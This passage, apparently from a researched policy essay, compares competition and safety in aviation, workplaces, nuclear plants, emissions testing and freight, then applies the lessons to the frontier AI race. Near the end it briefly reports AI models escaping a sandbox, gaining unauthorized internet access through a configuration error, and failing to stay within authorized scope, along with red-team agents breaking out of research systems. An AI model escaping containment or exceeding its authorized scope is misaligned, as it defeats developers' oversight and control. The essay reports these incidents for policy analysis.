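In aviation, as in trucking, financially weak companies seem to have been more dangerous even while the industry became safer. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accidents of 35 large US airlines in 1957–86 with their operating margins in the previous year. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents, particularly if they were small or midsize, yet the national accident rate kept falling after deregulation. Rose did not conclude from this whether deregulation had affected safety, since that would require knowing how much it had changed profits. But a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines in 1990–2007 found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study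 finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. If that is right, the risk may be greatest at a company that can just reach its profit target by spending a little less.

Evidence from ordinary workplaces is better because injuries there are common enough to study in detail. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched federal injury records for 2002–09 with the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces. They followed each workplace over time, as Miller and Saldanha did with trucking companies. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate.

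Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw followed the same workplaces over time. Many of the trucking studies compare one company with another, so some of the links they found could also disappear if researchers followed the same companies over time.

To test whether cash flow itself affects injuries, Cohn and Wardlaw then looked at three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007–08, and large swings in the price of oil. Injuries generally fell at companies that gained cash and rose at companies that lost it, especially those with heavy debts. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by roughly 8 to 12 percent. Some unmeasured difference between the companies could explain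 any one of these results, but it is less likely to explain all three because the events mostly affected different companies.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies that broke the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more power over them. The lenders' pressure to cut costs made workplaces less safe. In contrast, an older study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. But their sample was small, and a company can save money in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule.

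This evidence doesn't measure the effect of competition directly, but it supports one way competition could do harm, since companies short of cash seem to cut safety spending that would have paid for itself later. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value was about 6 percent lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in its injury rate, so owners seem to pay for a good part of the harm.

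### Nuclear plants after their sale

After American states began to open their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices, while the new owners sold power on the market. In the working paper *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2011) writes that some policymakers feared companies seeking profit would ignore safety, while others expected them to work hard to avoid expensive shutdowns.

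Owners have a strong incentive to keep their reactors running. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in revenue for every day it is out of service. A regulated utility could often pass such losses on to its customers.

Only some reactors were sold, so researchers could use the others as a comparison group. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at unsold plants from the change at sold ones. If safety problems fell from 10 to 6 a year at the sold plants and from 10 to 8 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be two fewer problems a year, because the other two would probably have disappeared anyway. In the published version of *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) applied this method to several measures of safety and found that safety improved after the sales, while the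 plants also generated more electricity.

This is good evidence that market prices need not make a dangerous industry careless, but it is much weaker evidence about the worst accidents. No American reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, so researchers can only count smaller problems. Those problems interrupt production, which gives owners a strong reason to prevent them. A meltdown could do far more damage than the owner could pay for, so the owner's incentive to guard against one is weaker.

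Nuclear operators also answer to a federal safety regulator and to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to inspect its own plants. This oversight may partly explain the good result. The new owners also bought plants that were worth running. Hausman (2014) noted in a London School of Economics blog article that some aging plants might have trouble staying profitable in the longer run. The workplace studies suggest that safety could be harder to maintain at such plants.

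### Exhaust tests and the lenient inspector

Many American states require drivers to have their cars' emissions tested and let private garages do the testing. A garage that fails a car protects the public from pollution but annoys the customer, who may take future repairs elsewhere. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year.

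Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the cars' model, age and mileage. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so one more rival meant a pass for about one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed.

Several comparisons suggest that the extra passes came from cheating to keep customers:

- Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, did not pass more of them when rivals were nearby.
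- Rivals had a clear effect on cars built before 2001, whose test was easier to manipulate, and almost none on newer ones.
- Rivals had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

New stations responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. This resembles the fear of "fly-by-night" truckers, and 40 percent of the new stations closed in their first year. But new stations with no rivals nearby were stricter than established ones. By the published estimates, new stations were more lenient than established ones only where they had five or more rivals.

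A study in Chile found far larger effects. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. The Chilean government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each local market, and it added a competitor in 13 markets. The study compared the same cars and companies before and after this change. The share of cars passing the emissions test rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new company opened, apparently because the existing company wanted a reputation for easy passes.

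The effect was greatest where a monopoly gained its first rival, and later rivals added little. This may explain why Bennett and colleagues found such a small effect in New York. They estimated that the first nearby rival had about three times the effect of the average one, which is still less than 0.3 percentage points. But a station with no rival within 0.2 miles may have several within a mile, so few New York stations were true monopolies. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competing companies, they too found almost no effect.

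Barahona and colleagues also report that air pollution rose by about 20 percent after a competitor arrived, but this figure is harder to accept. The government usually added competitors because the number of cars was growing, and more cars would cause more pollution even with honest tests. The researchers reduce this problem by looking at the timing of each entry, but 20 percent is a large increase for a change that affected only a small share of old cars. In California, Sanders and Sandler found that repairing cars after a failed test had no measurable effect on air pollution.

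Chilean stations check brakes and other safety equipment too. Pass rates for these checks also rose by about 5 percentage points, yet Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers who learn of a fault repair it later or drive more carefully until they do. Mechanical faults may also cause too few crashes for a change to be visible.

### When competition is most dangerous

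The different results make more sense in light of what customers want and who suffers if they do not get it.

| Service | What the customer wants | Who suffers if the company is careless | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Cheap, steady electricity | The owner in a shutdown, the public in a major accident | Safety improved after the sales |
| Air travel | A cheap and safe flight | Passengers and the airline | The accident rate kept falling |
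| Brake checks | A pass, but also working brakes | The driver and other road users | More passes, no increase found in accidents |
| Exhaust tests | A pass | People who breathe the air | More false passes |

Competition is most dangerous when customers benefit from carelessness that harms other people. A garage that passes a polluting car in an emissions test pleases the driver and loses nothing when the car pollutes a neighborhood. An airline has more reason to be careful, because a crash destroys its plane and its customers would have paid to avoid the crash.

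An industry can be safe even if its customers are poor judges of safety. Air travelers can hardly compare airlines on safety, because crashes are so rare. Moses and Savage report that a crash cost an airline only about 15 percent of one month's revenue in lost demand, and that the loss was temporary. Airlines must have had other reasons to be careful, including government inspections and the cost of a wrecked aircraft.

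Better information can even lower safety if customers want leniency, because it helps them find the most lenient company. In vehicle inspections, for example, a driver knows whether a garage passed the car, but the government can hardly tell whether the car deserved to pass. Telling customers more about safety is therefore useful only where they want to buy it.

Freight carriers have mixed incentives to operate safely. Railroads bear much of the cost of their own derailments, while truck crashes mostly kill people outside the truck. Trucking is therefore more like exhaust testing than railroading is, though the risk to truckers themselves still limits how careless they are.

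Safety inspectors need more protection from competition than the companies they inspect do. After privatizing its railways, Britain let Railtrack, which owned the track, approve the safety plans of the train operators that were its customers. By 2000 officials had decided this was inappropriate, and they gave the job to the state inspectorate.

Tougher standards alone may achieve little if inspectors still depend on the people they inspect. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 but revoked or suspended the licenses of only 175 stations, about 1.5 percent of those in the study.

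Barahona and colleagues would instead give each local market to a single inspection company and let companies compete only for the contract. They estimate that this would raise the benefits of Santiago's program from 3.6 to 5.9 times its costs. If a city needs several companies, they suggest assigning each driver to a station and charging drivers who switch, so that a station gains less by being lenient.

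## What do the freight cases imply for competition between frontier AI companies?

The freight cases offer only limited reassurance about frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models. Many people fear that these companies will neglect safety to keep up with their rivals, as people feared in 1980 that truckers would. But truckers had thin margins, while AI companies are competing for the lead. Trucking accidents were also frequent and mostly small, whereas the AI accident people fear most has never happened and might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

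Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of AI companies with deregulated truckers or railroads, so the reasoning below is new and not an established finding. The closest published work, Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), is about aviation and draws on interviews with experts from that industry. According to an announcement copied on Longterm Wiki, Hunt found limited evidence of a race to the bottom in AI and some evidence of a "(long, slow) race to the top".

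Hunt studied companies that put AI into aircraft, not companies that compete to build the most capable AI. In a summary of the report, Gupta (2020) describes an approach that starts with tasks such as maintenance and route planning and moves on to flight control once standards exist. A manufacturer gains little by rushing if regulators still have to approve the aircraft. American AI companies can release a new model without regulators' approval, so Hunt's result may not apply to them.

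### Why a race could reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. More teams or more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. Information about rivals' progress can also increase it, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to cut precautions.

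Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described the race in 2019 as a collective action problem. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they argued that companies match each other's cuts to safety, so all of them invest less in it than they would like and their positions in the race hardly change. The three also thought that customers, liability and regulation could push companies to invest more in safety.

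*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race between AI companies quantitatively. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Developing more capable AI sooner improves a company's chance of winning a prize, representing commercial leadership. Moving more slowly leaves more time for safety research, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them.

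A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard (for small risks, about the same as the chance of catastrophe) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning (7.5 percent), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). With these values, which are Gan's, the threshold is 8.25 percent. If the companies chose a common pace, the threshold would be 0.25 percent, because one of them would win the prize at any speed. A month of delay that cut the hazard by 1 percent would therefore benefit the industry as a whole, but no company would accept it alone.

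The table shows the results for the period from when AI automates software engineering for machine learning to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Situation | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53 percent |
| Three companies share a pace, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47 percent |
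| Three companies choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Three companies share the pace that is best for them jointly | 69 months | 6 percent |

These numbers are only illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the reward for speed so that racing companies would move at the scenario's pace, so the model cannot show how hard real companies race. It also leaves out what customers pay during the race, which is the main reason a company might profit from being safe.

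In the model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept their old pace. But they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Some truckers seem to have reacted similarly to electronic logs, by driving faster when they could no longer drive extra hours.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing companies may release AI too early if the first to release it gains an advantage, particularly if their technologies are similar. But they may also wait too long, because they can learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk themselves. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that, in a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, splitting the industry's resources among more companies shifts those resources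 toward speed.

There is less direct evidence that companies invest too little in safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The paper attributes a race to the bottom to competition, but the survey measured only what experts would prefer, and they might have given the same answer if the industry had only one company.

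### Why competition could reward safety

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competitive pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to improve alignment, which means making AI behave as people intend. This is plausible for everyday faults, because a coding assistant that deletes a customer's files will lose that customer.

In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build products on an AI system bear some of the cost when it behaves unsafely, so they will pay the developer more for a safer one. Competition between those businesses generally increases the developer's investment in safety. This result doesn't cover competition between developers, which could still reduce that investment.

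Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long said that his company can make AI companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls this a "race to the top", though he also warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. As an example, he later said that companies almost always become more interested in a responsible practice when candidates who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it.

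Skilled researchers are scarce, so their preferences may well influence companies. But thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. Amodei also has an interest in telling this story, and the story does not show that the practices his rivals copied were the ones that matter most for safety.

A bank will notice if an AI model invents figures, but it cannot easily tell whether the same model would help someone build a biological weapon. Freight shippers similarly judged truckers mostly by damaged cargo and could miss other safety problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It adds that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

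Competition therefore probably makes AI more reliable for the people who pay for it, while doing much less to protect everyone else.

### How frontier AI differs from freight

| | Trucking | Railroads | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss? | Mostly people outside the truck | The railroad pays for wrecked trains and track, but most of the dead are trespassers and motorists | Customers and the developer for everyday faults, the public for the worst harms |
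| Can buyers see safety? | Partly, from damaged cargo | Partly, from damage and delays | They see everyday faults but not rare dangers |
| How many accidents are there to learn from? | Thousands of deaths a year | Thousands of accidents a year | Few serious incidents and no catastrophe |
| Could one accident be catastrophic? | Only locally | Only locally, though a chemical release can empty a town | Possibly for the whole world |
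| Did a safety regulator with inspectors exist? | Yes, but it had too few inspectors | Yes | Only in part |
| Where does the pressure come from? | Thin margins | Lack of money before 1980, investors more recently | The race for the lead |

A leading AI company can pay for far more harm than a small trucker can. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A $10 billion accident would cost less than 1 percent of that. But a catastrophe could do more damage than the company is worth, and the company would then be like a trucker with few assets, who never pays for most of the harm.

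Requiring AI companies to carry insurance, as Congress did with truckers, would help with smaller accidents. It would help less with catastrophes, because insurers have no past claims to base prices on and could not pay for a worldwide disaster.

With so few AI accidents, it is also hard to tell whether competition is making AI less safe. GAO had 8,751 truck accidents to study and still could not settle how a carrier's finances affected its safety. There has been no AI catastrophe in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, but that is weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 10 percent every year, there would have been about a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of four years without one. The models have also changed so much that the early years are a poor guide to the next year.

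Airlines also have few crashes to study, so they look for warning signs. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes a system in which anyone working in aviation can report a problem anonymously and without punishment. Safety scientists then search the combined data for patterns that could lead to an accident. AI companies already have incidents they could report to such a system. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

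The studies of truckers in financial trouble are less useful for understanding the leading AI companies. Anthropic raised about $81 billion from its share sale, so it hardly lacks the money for safety work. A delay mainly threatens the leaders' competitive position, which makes them more like the profitable railroads that kept cutting costs to please investors than the truckers who could not afford new brakes. The research on distressed carriers may be more relevant to the many other AI companies that are start-ups losing a great deal of money.

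### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is the clearest sign that competition weakened a safety commitment, because the company made pausing depend on how far ahead of its rivals it was. The change does not show that any of Anthropic's models became more dangerous.

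In fact, Anthropic seems to have given up some of its lead in the same months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog article, reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. If so, the company's promises were a poor guide to its conduct. But nobody knows when it would have released Mythos without rivals.

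OpenAI paused some of its training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, another model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

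During the second pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several more vulnerabilities. OpenAI had been training its most capable models on these systems until the pause, so it had not checked the systems well enough. Competition may have been the reason, but a company without rivals could have made the same mistakes.

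The pauses show that a company can stop even in a close race. But each followed a failure that OpenAI could hardly ignore, and 11 days is a small sacrifice. Railroads similarly repair a line after a derailment because the wreck blocks their own trains. The pauses are better evidence that companies react to accidents that hurt them than that companies will prevent accidents that mainly hurt others.

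OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of caution because the company acted before customers could have an accident with the model. It shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers might have disliked a model that exceeded its instructions, so the decision fits the view that the market rewards safety. It does not show what OpenAI would do with a model that served customers well but endangered other people.

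#### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation on November 30 and described Anthropic's steps to slow down. The company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident led to the delay. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

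Under Gan's formula, if a company falls six weeks behind two equal rivals, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33 to 31 percent, and its expected value falls by a little over 3 percent. That loss is real but not large, if Gan's invented numbers are roughly right. The actual loss may be lower, since UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up part of the lost time.

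The delay also looks small compared with how much the company has sped up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, progress that used to take the company a year takes six months. With a six-week delay, it would still finish about four and a half months sooner than before.

The 15.9 percent rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Tech Trenches notes that a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in the prospectus for its share sale. The same document warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. Outsiders cannot check the delay, because only Anthropic knew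 the original date.

Under another new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that Anthropic would accept a much longer wait if its rivals had to wait too, as the race models predict. It could also be that proposing a long wait is easier than following one.

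#### Calls to slow down together

Other companies have asked for shared limits. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that on September 12, within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace. On November 30 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each one. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after the September statements there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

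These calls fit a collective action problem, in which each company would slow down if the others did. They are weak evidence on their own, because a chief executive can ask for limits without giving anything up. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, does not think AI needs to slow down, but his company would sell fewer chips if it did.

### Who checks the companies?

Truck inspectors could order unsafe trucks off the road, but AI inspectors in the United States mostly lack comparable power. The main national measure for AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, it contains no penalties and no limit on development speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster. Illinois has passed an audit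 law that makes outside checks a legal obligation instead of a promise.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose AI. It can demand information, evaluate models, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Truckers in the early 1990s paid an average penalty of $4,000. But the law mainly covers models on the European market, and the models that escaped at OpenAI were still in development.

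Truck inspectors in the 1980s had to find thousands of new firms and reached only some of them. AI inspectors have a large advantage because only a few well-known companies train frontier models. A small, expert staff could visit all of them every month, though recruiting people with the right skills would be harder than identifying the companies.

Truck audits often measured paperwork better than safety. An AI auditor who checks only that a company has a safety policy could make the same mistake. Amodei proposes placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside each company, which would let them see what people actually do. He compares them with bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

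The evaluators would also need to be independent. METR could examine Anthropic's development speed only because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator who criticizes a company too harshly may not be invited back, just as a garage that fails too many cars in exhaust tests loses customers. It would be safer for a government agency to choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on the whole industry.

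### Which lessons carry over

#### Tying speed to safety

The FRA's track standards, which let trains run faster only on better track, are a useful example for AI regulation. Amodei wants the government to block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match, and OpenAI's proposal is similar. Under such a rule, a company that wanted to move faster would have to invest in safety first. The rule would also apply to its rivals, so the company would lose less of its competitive position by being careful.

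An engineer can measure whether a rail is worn, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether people can control a very capable AI. OpenAI suggested tracking how accurately a model predicts text as a rough measure of its intelligence, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that companies calculate this differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Even a perfect measure of capability would not show whether the safeguards work.

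#### Keeping safety rules apart from protection

Freight history also gives a reason to be suspicious when companies ask for regulation, because ICC control protected established carriers from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and small ones cannot. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is public and most people distrust the industry.

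Sacks's warning is a good reason to design the rules carefully, but not to do without them. The 1980 laws showed that safety rules do not depend on control of prices and entry. An AI law could apply only to the most capable models and leave prices and customers alone. Amodei says his rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide where the frontier begins. A low threshold would strengthen Sacks's argument.

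Companies that privately agree to slow AI development face a legal risk. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to do so, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Congress could exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law, as it once exempted the carriers' rate bureaus, but the exemption should not cover agreements to set prices or divide customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that companies work together on safety research, which poses less danger to customers than an agreement to release fewer products.

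#### Where freight is a poor guide

The railroads' recovery does not show that higher profits will make AI safer, because the railroads knew how to repair track but lacked the money. Despite having the money, AI companies do not yet know how to guarantee control of much more capable systems, and they may spend extra profit on faster development.

Governments also had time to correct mistakes in trucking. Congress could take six years after 1980 to strengthen the safety laws because new firms drove only a small share of the miles and each crash harmed a limited number of people. If one careless AI company could cause a worldwide disaster, its small market share would not limit the harm. The industry's average safety, which looked reassuring in trucking, would matter less than the safety of its most reckless company.

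Finally, Congress could set rules for every interstate trucker, but it cannot for every AI company. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. If a few months would be enough, American rules could work alone while the lead lasts. The freight cases cannot settle whether American rules would be enough, because no American trucker had to worry that a foreign rival outside the rules would take over the market.
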